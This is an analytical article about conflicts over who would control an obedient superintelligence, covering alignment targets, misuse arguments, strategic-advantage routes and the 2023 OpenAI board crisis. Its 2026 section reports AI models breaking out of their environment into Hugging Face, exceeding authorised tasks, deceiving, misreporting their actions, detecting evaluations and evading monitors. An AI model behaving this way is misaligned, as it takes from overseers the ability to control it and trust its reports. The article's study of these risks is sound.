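# Struggles for Power over an Aligned Superintelligence

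## What changes when a superintelligence obeys its controllers?

Struggles for power over an aligned superintelligence are conflicts that could break out among people, companies and states if somebody built an AI system far more capable than any human and it did what its controllers wanted. Most writing on the dangers of such a system is about the chance that it would escape human control. A smaller body of work is about who would control it if it did not escape, what they could do to everyone else, and whether they could keep their position. The subject is hypothetical, so the evidence consists of theory, scenarios, comparisons with earlier coups and arms races, and the recent conduct of laboratories and governments.

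A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith limits the comparison to tasks where such superiority is possible, which excludes tic-tac-toe. A superintelligence need not be the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build.

Superintelligence might arrive through an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces the next, and does it faster than the generation before. This speed matters in a contest over power because a developer that starts a few months ahead could end up much further ahead. That lead may or may not amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

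An AI system's controllers, or principals, are the people or institutions whose instructions or interests it is designed to serve. An aligned system pursues the goals its controllers intend, whether or not those goals are good for anyone else.

### Obedience to whom, and to what

Carlsmith describes a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army. If the AI invades a neighbouring country because the dictator wanted the territory, it has not necessarily "gone rogue", a term Carlsmith reserves for power-seeking that neither the user nor the designer intended. The AI does go rogue if it ignores the dictator's instructions or refuses to hand back control of the army.

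His standard for solving the alignment problem is narrow in the same way. People must have built superintelligent agents, avoided losing control to them, and become able to safely use their main abilities. A totalitarian regime that used those abilities mostly for bad ends could meet the standard. So could a careful laboratory with too little power to stop more reckless rivals. Meeting the standard would therefore mean that the machine obeys somebody, but it wouldn't settle how its controllers gained that control or who could take it from them.

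*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses the term "alignment target" for the group whose goals a system is supposed to share. The target might be the designers, the users, all humans, or all moral patients (beings whose interests count morally). Developers also have to choose whether the system acts on the target's orders, interests, or written rules. Suppose a head of government tells a superintelligence, "Keep my rivals out of office." Nobody has run this experiment, so the responses described here are inferences from the definitions.

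A system aligned to instructions looks for an effective way to carry out a leader's order to win an election. It might write better speeches, but it might also fabricate evidence against opposition candidates and tamper with the count if the leader has not ruled that out. The system is not loyal to the leader personally. If the opposition obtains the leader's credentials and gives the reverse order, the system works just as hard for the opposition.

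A system aligned to the leader's own interests treats an order to rig the election as evidence of what the leader wants. It may decline because exposure would send the leader to prison, and suggest a method less likely to be discovered. It may also act without an order, for example by damaging the reputation of a popular minister who has not yet considered standing. The opposition would gain little from stolen credentials, because the system would recognise their orders as a threat to the leader.

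Other systems follow a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI system should behave and whose instructions take priority. If the document forbids electoral fraud but permits campaign work, the system will write speeches but refuse to alter the vote count. Control over the system then depends largely on who may amend the document. Drafters also fail to foresee some cases. An instruction to "obey the lawful government", for example, doesn't settle whom to obey when two people each claim to lead it. Carlsmith compares the difficulty of working out what the drafters intended to that of applying the American constitution to a technology its authors never imagined.

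A system aligned to humanity's interests would weigh the interests of the rivals, the voters and people abroad as well as the leader's, so it would probably refuse the order. It might also refuse an elected government's legitimate orders whenever its estimate of the common good differed from the government's. Somebody also has to decide, before training, how the system should weigh the interests of billions of people who disagree with one another, and that person or group holds considerable power while deciding.

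Controllers also change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if its goals match what its target wants now, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the target's wishes change. Suppose a leader wants fair elections when training ends but no longer wants them three years later. Only a dynamically aligned system would then help the leader avoid holding them.

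### Friederich's argument

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that success at alignment would itself create a catastrophic risk. A completely aligned system, he wrote, "by definition, tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Because such a system would be far more capable than any human, operators with a monopoly or near-monopoly on it could hold more power than any present technology confers, including nuclear weapons. They might use that power well for a time, but Friederich expects this to end, either because power changes them or because new operators replace them.

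Friederich argues that reserving the system for elected leaders and binding them with rules would not remove the danger, because a system aligned with the leader would not resist when the leader broke the rules. He compares it to a police force that puts the leader's intentions above the law. Other people would have to resist a leader whom the system had strengthened. He therefore thinks the danger lasts as long as the aligned AI does, unlike the risk from misaligned AI, which should fall once engineers learn how to prevent misalignment.

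The argument needs four premises, some more secure than others. One is that the alignment target is narrow. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use basic set theory to show that this does not follow from the definition of alignment. If the system gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside the target, nothing limits how badly those people may fare. But if the target includes every moral patient, nobody is outside it, and the conclusion no longer follows from the meaning of "alignment". Friederich proposes an AI tied to no particular person. He calls it unaligned, but others might describe it as aligned with everybody, so part of this disagreement is about vocabulary. The practical question is whether anyone would build a system with such a broad target and keep it broad.

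The set-theoretic version depends on the further assumption that the system takes orders from any member of A. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, restating Friederich's concern, write that every subset of A could use the system for its own benefit. But if the system acts only on what the members agree on, a subset cannot use it for its own benefit without the others, and a disagreement within the group may leave it idle.

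Friederich's second premise, that cognitive ability turns into power over people, is plausible, but how quickly this would happen is uncertain. Carlsmith observes that physical experiments and new infrastructure may delay the benefits of superintelligence, and the same delays would slow a seizure of power that needed new weapons or factories. The third premise, a monopoly or near-monopoly, depends on how far ahead the leading project is and whether others can catch up or steal the system. Friederich allows that several operators might keep one another in check, though he doubts that this arrangement would be stable. It would also do little for citizens living under any one operator.

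The last premise is that misuse becomes nearly certain given enough time. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one such event over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising after that. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and falls steadily, halving every ten years, the total never reaches 15 per cent. Friederich's conclusion therefore requires that no institution or design keeps reducing the danger, which is an assumption about both politics and AI.

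### Can better alignment raise the risk of misuse?

After rejecting the argument from definition, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim that many current methods for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They reason that a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that behaves unpredictably or pursues its own aims, and that alignment methods remove this obstacle.

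Alignment methods work for almost any goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. In constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons instead. In representation engineering, researchers insert patterns inside the network to make the model more or less honest, for example. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, the developers of constitutional AI acknowledged in 2022 that their technique also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

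The methods a person can use depend on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it messages can try a jailbreak, an input designed to get around its safety training. Retraining requires deeper access. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, so for now only designers can use it, unless the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen. The people best placed to redirect a superintelligence would therefore be its builders and anyone able to coerce them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention governments, corporations and dictators. Present-day safety training would not hinder such people much, because a tiny amount of further training can overwrite it.

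The paper considers a serious reply, that a superintelligent agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably resist most of it successfully. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that developers would want to build such an agent, since customers prefer assistants that do as they are told. Many safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside, but this would also let a usurper repurpose them.

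The case for the tradeoff depends on the assumptions that methods tested on language models would still work on a superintelligence, and that control over the system improves faster than its resistance to bad orders. There is little evidence for either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine a handful of techniques in a young field and call the matter "necessarily speculative". They also identify work that might avoid the tradeoff, such as research on robustness, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable given unusual or hostile inputs. Some political measures, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring outside risk assessments, could reduce both dangers at once.

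If a misaligned superintelligence had already disempowered humanity, no human could misuse it, so some of the added misuse risk from alignment exists simply because people remain in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment, but their argument supports the view that a laboratory which improves its control over a system should also ask who else could exercise that control.

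### Four contests

In practice, a superintelligence would have owners, engineers, a government with jurisdiction over them, and foreign governments watching, though the word "operators" in these arguments suggests a single party with one will. The table separates four hypothetical contests that could follow, and one could lead into another.

| Contest | Illustrative case | What the obedient system changes |
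|---|---|---|
| One faction against the rest of its own country | A president or company head with a small staff, against courts, parliament and voters | The faction needs fewer people to carry out its orders |
| Members of the controlling group against each other | Two officials who share authority over the system | The member whose orders take priority can push the other out |
| State against state | A government without a superintelligence, against one about to obtain it | The government that is behind may prefer to act before the gap widens |
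| Several superintelligence-holders against each other | Two or more powers, each with its own system | Each can block the others, and each can also attack with greater skill |

The choice of alignment target affects each of these contests differently. A specification that forbids election fraud may stop a domestic faction from taking power but do nothing about a war between states. A system aligned to one person settles the contest within the controlling group by excluding everyone else from control.

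### How far off the premise is in late 2026

These contests could begin in earnest only if a superintelligence existed and reliably did what its controllers wanted. As of late November 2026, neither has been shown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, the company's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of the arrival of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines that as AI able to outperform humans across most economically valuable work, a lower bar than superintelligence.

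The claims about obedience contradict one another. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes the model as the company's most aligned yet. After its agents left their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but the test covers one kind of failure and OpenAI measured the result itself.

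Within days OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter about the longer term, saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios, which reported both statements, also quoted the New York legislator Alex Bores, who said that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His suspicion is about what the laboratories want from governments, and it gives little reason to think that they have secretly solved alignment.

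At the end of September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI did so because the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI intended to investigate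 the cause and keep using the same base model, with further training that rewards the correct behaviour.

These are failures of the simplest kind of alignment, which is following instructions and reporting the results honestly. They would be as much of a problem for a conspirator as for an office worker. A general who plans a coup with a system that misreports its actions cannot know whether it has carried out the plan.

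OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI published its safety findings in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and the newsletter thezvi reproduced the main ones in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of trouble.

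Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, took unchanged scores as a sign of lost ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. That inference is his, not OpenAI's, but a good score is weaker evidence when the model knows it is being tested. He granted that, for now, monitors can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That rating concerns the ability that would drive an intelligence explosion and does not show that one has begun.

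The first of these struggles may not require reliable obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that partial alignment could be enough for a single catastrophic act of misuse, even if the controllers could not trust the system with a long plan. A faction in a hurry might accept a model that its developers would refuse to release.

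## How large an advantage would the first superintelligence give?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths that is sufficient for world domination. He asked whether one AI project could gain such a lead and use it to form a singleton, his word for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all of the world's major coordination problems.

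*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) summarizes Bostrom's reasoning for a reading group. In earlier technological races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom thought a gap of this size might give the leader a decisive advantage if the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, were fast. Progress would be quickest near the end, so a second project could start its takeoff before the first had finished and still be far inferior when the first reached superintelligence. Leaks would narrow the gap, as would a government that regulated the leader or confiscated its winnings. The winning team could be small if most of the necessary ideas were already public.

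Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to be more willing than a group of humans to use the advantage. But if the system is aligned, its controllers make that choice, and people have declined such a chance before. For some years after 1945, only the United States had atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Eisenhower balked at how many people would die. Govind Pimpale gives this example in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, and his definition of the advantage includes political will. He says an actor has the advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly do so. This requires less than ruling the world, though he expects such an actor to dominate eventually.

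The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed an opposing view to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling an invention to everybody than by using it alone. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano thought was conceivable but unlikely. A developer that spends $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same output.

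Six routes to a decisive advantage recur in this literature. Nobody has taken any of them, so the requirements in the table are rough judgements based on the arguments that follow.

| Route | Time | Materials | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Months to years | Chips, data centres, electricity | A small staff, once AI systems do most of the research |
| Economic growth | Years, or months if factories can copy themselves very quickly | Machines, energy, raw materials, foreign components | Workers and trading partners, until robots replace them |
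| New weapons | Months at the least, more probably years | Laboratories, test sites, factories | Engineers, and armed forces willing to adopt the weapon |
| Cyber operations | Hours to months | Computers and network access | Little, except to reach machines that are cut off from networks |
| Persuasion | Weeks to years | Ways of reaching an audience | The people persuaded have to act |
| Weakening nuclear deterrence | Probably years | Sensors, missile defences or strike forces on a very large scale | Armed forces, and leaders who accept the risk of failure |

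### Faster AI research

A lead in AI research would speed up progress along the other routes. Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles every four months and that one laboratory is three months ahead of its rival. The leader is then ahead by three quarters of a doubling, a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Now suppose that the leader's AI systems make its research ten times faster, so that its capability doubles every 0.4 months. If the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader's capability will have doubled 7.5 times by then, putting it ahead by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 180.

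The calculation leaves out most of what could slow the leader down. Experiments take time to run, chips are scarce, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If research sped up threefold instead of tenfold, the same lead would give a factor of less than 5. If the rival stole enough to cut its delay to one month, the tenfold speed-up would give a factor of less than 6. "Capability" also has no fixed meaning here, and a laboratory with 180 times as much of it does not have 180 times as many weapons or factories.

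The leader might also not be alone during the speed-up. According to Pimpale, many people who discussed the subject in the early 2010s pictured an explicitly programmed AI that could rewrite itself without long training and go from human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks. Language models need long training runs, so he expects a takeoff of months to years, with several projects taking off at once and none far ahead. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that nobody knows what conditions such self-improvement requires or where it would stop. He separates the claim that some possible AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort, and evidence for the first does little to support the second.

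### Economic growth

A country might also come to dominate through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Suppose that a country with 25 per cent of world output, about the American share, doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. Its share would rise to 56 per cent after two years and 90 per cent after five.

This second illustration leaves out trade, copying and any attempt by other countries to stop the leader. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the others keep growing at 3 per cent. If they learned to double their output every year from the third year onwards, the leader's share would remain at 56 per cent.

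In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson argues that an economic lead could widen even if every country had the same technology. At present, output can be used to build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, output can also be used to add labour, which produces more output, and growth may accelerate as the economy gets bigger. Davidson uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The implied growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. When the larger economy reaches infinity under this formula, one that started at half its size has only doubled. Real economies would meet physical limits long before that, and most economists do not expect AI to accelerate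 growth much.

Davidson then considers trade, which makes countries behave like one larger economy. A leader with 25 per cent of world output would therefore fall behind if the other 75 per cent formed a bloc, and would need more than half to be sure of pulling away. He finds it plausible that whichever country leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise from a much larger starting share could take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

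No country makes everything it needs; semiconductors are the obvious example. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of the smaller total, and if its output then doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also reduce its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

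Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. More recently, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. American AI would also be most profitable where it could direct existing workers and factories, and most of those are abroad. A superintelligence might teach a German manufacturer to build advanced robots, for example, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to bar American companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so as part of an alliance against authoritarian states, or if a small group had seized power at home. Otherwise, he expects a lot of copying.

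His essay also considers a single company that tries to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has $1 trillion of factories and machines and nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because it would have superintelligence rather than just human-level AI, but he still thinks it would probably fail.

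### Would the leader hold its rivals back?

Readers argued with Davidson in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the copy of his essay on the forum LessWrong. His main critic was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, since the commenter calls *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion, his own best guess. The critic objected that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If the leading country advanced at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy a new machine, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the secret work and hardly any humans knew the details.

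Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would have AI too. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation, since imitators start with clues that inventors lack. It turned out that the critic had assumed only one country had superintelligence, while Davidson had assumed that others had something comparable or could buy access. Davidson then estimated that in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He conceded that Germany, using Chinese AI six months behind the frontier, might then be too slow to catch up.

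Followers could still recover if AI progress levelled off while factories took many years to transform. The critic replied that the leader, knowing a rival was six months from matching it, would look for ways to delay that rival, perhaps with new weapons or political manoeuvres. A company might persuade its government to merge all domestic computing power into one project, run by the company, in the name of beating China. Davidson objected that cyberattacks are illegal and sometimes detected, that legislation is slow, and that governments dislike private monopolies on critical technology. The critic thought a general sense of emergency would weaken these obstacles.

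Their dispute about ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, shows why it matters whether the leading AI company can delay its rivals. Davidson expected ASML to bargain hard, because it could refuse the leader and deal with the runner-up six months later. His critic suggested that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since ASML keeps secrets on machines without internet access and in employees' heads, and he thought that starting again with the suppliers would take many months. But he agreed that if the leader could hold back every rival for years, for example by sabotage, ASML would have no other company to wait for. He said this was probably his critic's strongest argument.

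The critic's account of the motive is convincing, because a leader who expects to lose the advantage in six months has a clear reason to prolong it. The means are much less certain, because they depend on superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion, which nobody has observed, and on controllers willing to order sabotage against their own allies or fellow citizens.

### Weapons and the battlefield

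In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". The critic on LessWrong supported this claim by arguing that at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of military progress, and that a small country with weapons from 50 years in the future could defeat a great power.

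That calculation holds only if testing and manufacture speed up as much as design. Pimpale expects the earliest dangerous weapons to be ones people can already foresee and might have built within 20 to 50 years anyway. This would spare the leader some basic research, but its army would still have to learn to use the new weapons, which may fail when first used in the field.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a broader case against a decisive military lead. He considers separately two advantages that artificial general intelligence could have over humans, making better decisions and making them faster.

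Weisiger argues that better decisions help less than one might expect, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. In the children's game of matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin will win half the time, however intelligent the opponent. His own example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded through deception but was a tremendous gamble. Had the French and British commanders understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A superior intelligence might have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan would still have been a gamble. On a modern battlefield, defenders disperse, hide and trade territory for time, so even the best attack on a well-prepared defence leads to heavy losses. An early military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit.

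Speed could make a bigger difference. Weisiger accepts that AI might direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defences, or make the whole battlefield visible. But in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and few systems survive for long under modern firepower. An army built around AI would therefore need constant replacements, and would be limited by how fast factories could supply them. Weisiger thinks many of the benefits of speed will arrive with less advanced AI, before anyone has general AI. Defenders would also benefit from AI.

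He concludes that the first country to have the technology would gain a real but limited advantage. Governments would then have little reason for secrecy or for a preventive attack, unless they came to believe the more dramatic claims.

This argument is strong for wars between forces of roughly the same technological generation, but weaker against a superintelligence that has had time to build. The coin-tosser is safe only while both players have the same two moves, and a leader with new weapons might have moves the defender cannot counter. Resupply would also be less limited if robots could build more robot factories, as in Davidson's growth scenario. Weisiger's case is therefore most convincing for the first months, when a superintelligence would have designs but few new factories, and when a short lead would have to be used.

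### Cyber operations and persuasion

Cyber operations need the least equipment of any route, and they could begin as soon as the system was running. Weisiger thinks this is the field where AI is most likely to outperform humans by a wide margin. Current AI systems can already break into real networks, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. Disabling a country is much harder. Russia has had every incentive to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine, but it has not managed to disable the country. Weisiger also sees no reliable way for an AI to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. A human accomplice could carry something across, but the operation would then depend on people.

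The critic on LessWrong expected a superintelligence to be very good at persuasion, lobbying and bribery, and to use them against institutions run by fallible people. Weisiger replies to such claims that no wording, however perfect, would turn soldiers, officials or citizens against their own core interests. People who suspected that a message came from a hostile AI might resist more stubbornly. His objection is strongest for propaganda aimed at an enemy population. It is weaker for bribes, or for advice from a system that an official already trusts, because the target may see nothing contrary to their interests.

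Force and persuasion together may not be enough to govern a defeated country. Weisiger observes that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. Mateusz adds Vietnam and North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have only Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Outsiders could overpower the islanders, but have not found a way to impose their will that they consider morally acceptable. The comparison matters less if the superintelligence's controllers do not share those moral limits, or if, as in Pimpale's definition, they only want to stop others from building rival technology.

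### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle to all these routes. In his exchange with Davidson, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both can threaten enormous damage in return. He argued that once a state has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, greater wealth no longer gives a rival the power to coerce it.

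According to Pimpale, the threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to order it, enough of their weapons would survive, and the retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way that matters to it. An attacker might try to kill the leaders before they could give the order, destroy every missile and submarine, or protect its own population with missile defences and shelters. Software alone can do little of this, because finding submarines requires sensors across whole oceans and missile defence requires many interceptors. The attacker also couldn't fully test any of these measures before relying on them.

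Davidson argued that a country with a massive economic lead would gain a technological lead too, and at some point could probably remove its enemies' ability to retaliate. That may well be true of a lead that lasts for years. Weisiger is more persuasive about a lead of a few months. Hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, and a single successful retaliatory strike could do intolerable damage, so he can hardly imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming attack. Even if a superintelligent adviser assured them that the attack would probably work, they would still be risking such a strike.

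### How long are the leads in 2026?

Laboratories hold their leads only briefly. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a new model has taken first place 17 times, and the median model has stayed there for about seven weeks. A laboratory can lead for longer than any of its models, because its next model sometimes replaces its last one at the top, as when OpenAI's o1 succeeded its own o1-mini in December 2024. Google DeepMind took the record at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 about two weeks later.

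Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, Epoch AI reported in May. The average gap in score was 8 points. If the frontier improves by 14 points a year, it would need almost seven months to gain 8 points, so the size of a lead depends partly on whether it is measured in months or in points.

Estimates of the American lead over China differ more. Epoch AI's comparison, with data to December 2025, puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored about as well as Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had that spring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts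 it at 2.7 per cent. These findings are compatible because a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Arena text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Epoch's seven-month average may therefore be out of date, although one ranking does not measure every ability.

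Published models can also give a false picture of who is ahead. A commenter in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* noted that Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, roughly matched an Anthropic model released in February, which suggests a gap of two months. But Anthropic was already using its stronger Mythos model internally in February, so the commenter put the real gap at about six months. During an intelligence explosion, a laboratory would have even more reason to keep its best system for its own research.

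Leads are short today partly because of what the leaders sell and publish. Davidson notes that a single graph in OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems much easier to build, and that rivals can train their models on the output of any system a laboratory sells access to. If the leader stopped selling its best system, followers would lose this help just as the leader's own research sped up. A lead that had stayed at a few months for years could then grow quickly.

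A lead in AI models might also not bring a lead in manufacturing. According to The Next Web's figures from the Stanford report, private investment in AI is $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China, but China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and is ahead in energy infrastructure. If the first superintelligence were American, China might be better equipped to build what the system designed, if China could obtain the designs or produce its own system soon afterwards.

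## Who could compete for control, and with what means?

A laboratory with a short lead still depends on its staff, its funders, the companies that supply its computing power and the government of the country where it works. Any of them might try to decide what its best system does. Some would rely on formal authority, meaning a legal or contractual right to give orders, and others on practical control, meaning the ability to run, change, copy or switch off the system. For example, a board of directors may have the authority to stop a training run but need someone with access to the system to do it.

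The means in this table exist today. The last column is a judgement about when they would stop working, and nobody can test it yet.

| Actor | Means | When the means lose force |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Directing staff; approving training runs, access and the model specification | When the board dismisses them and the staff accept it |
| Board | Dismissing the chief executive; changing company policy | When staff and funders side with the chief executive, or AI has replaced the staff who would carry out the board's orders |
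| Investors | Withholding money; voting shares; suing | When the company no longer needs new money |
| Staff with technical access | Running, changing, copying or stopping the model; resigning together; reporting wrongdoing | When AI systems do their work and guard the access |
| Rival laboratories | Hiring staff away; copying products; offering customers an alternative | When the leader is too far ahead to replace |
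| Owners of chips and data centres | Cutting off machines or refusing new ones | When the laboratory owns enough machines or can move elsewhere |
| Head of state | Contracts, regulation and emergency orders; command of the armed forces | When officials refuse, or the controllers can resist arrest and seizure |
| Armed forces and intelligence services | Occupying sites; spying; sabotage | When AI-run defences can stop them |
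| Legislature | Passing laws; controlling budgets; removing leaders | When events move faster than legislation, or the executive ignores it |
| Courts | Voiding orders; awarding damages | When rulings come too late, or officials disobey them |
| Foreign governments | Stealing the model; withholding parts; seizing data centres on their territory; attacking | When the leader can protect its systems and replace foreign suppliers |
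| Wider public | Voting, striking, protesting, boycotting | When leaders no longer need workers, soldiers or elections |

### Inside the company

The chief executive normally decides what the company trains and who may use it. Senior staff draft the model specification, and the chief executive or the board can order changes to it. But a new specification has no effect until engineers train the model to follow it, and an engineer who can start a training run could also train the model on something else.

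Investors have less direct control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually receive board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Investors who control the board can influence the budget, the choice of senior managers and any sale of the company, but they can't log in to the model. A stock market listing adds owners with even less access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

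### OpenAI in November 2023

The board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November 2023, that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor and the main supplier of computing power, had no seat on the board, so it could not vote on the decision.

The board's authority lasted less than a week. Fan and Nguyen recount that by the day after Altman's dismissal, there were reports that the board wanted him back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 19 November, it instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned on the day of the dismissal, to run a new AI laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow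 them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them all of jobs.

Altman and Brockman returned on 22 November. Adam D'Angelo, a director at the time of the dismissal, stayed on as a member of the new three-person board. Neither Altman nor Brockman initially received a seat, but Altman later rejoined the board.

The employees could resign and leave the board running an almost empty company, without disputing that it had the legal right to dismiss Altman. Microsoft's offer to hire them made this threat credible, because AI researchers who resign lose access to the chips they need for their work, and Microsoft had plenty. Nobody knows how many would have moved to Microsoft.

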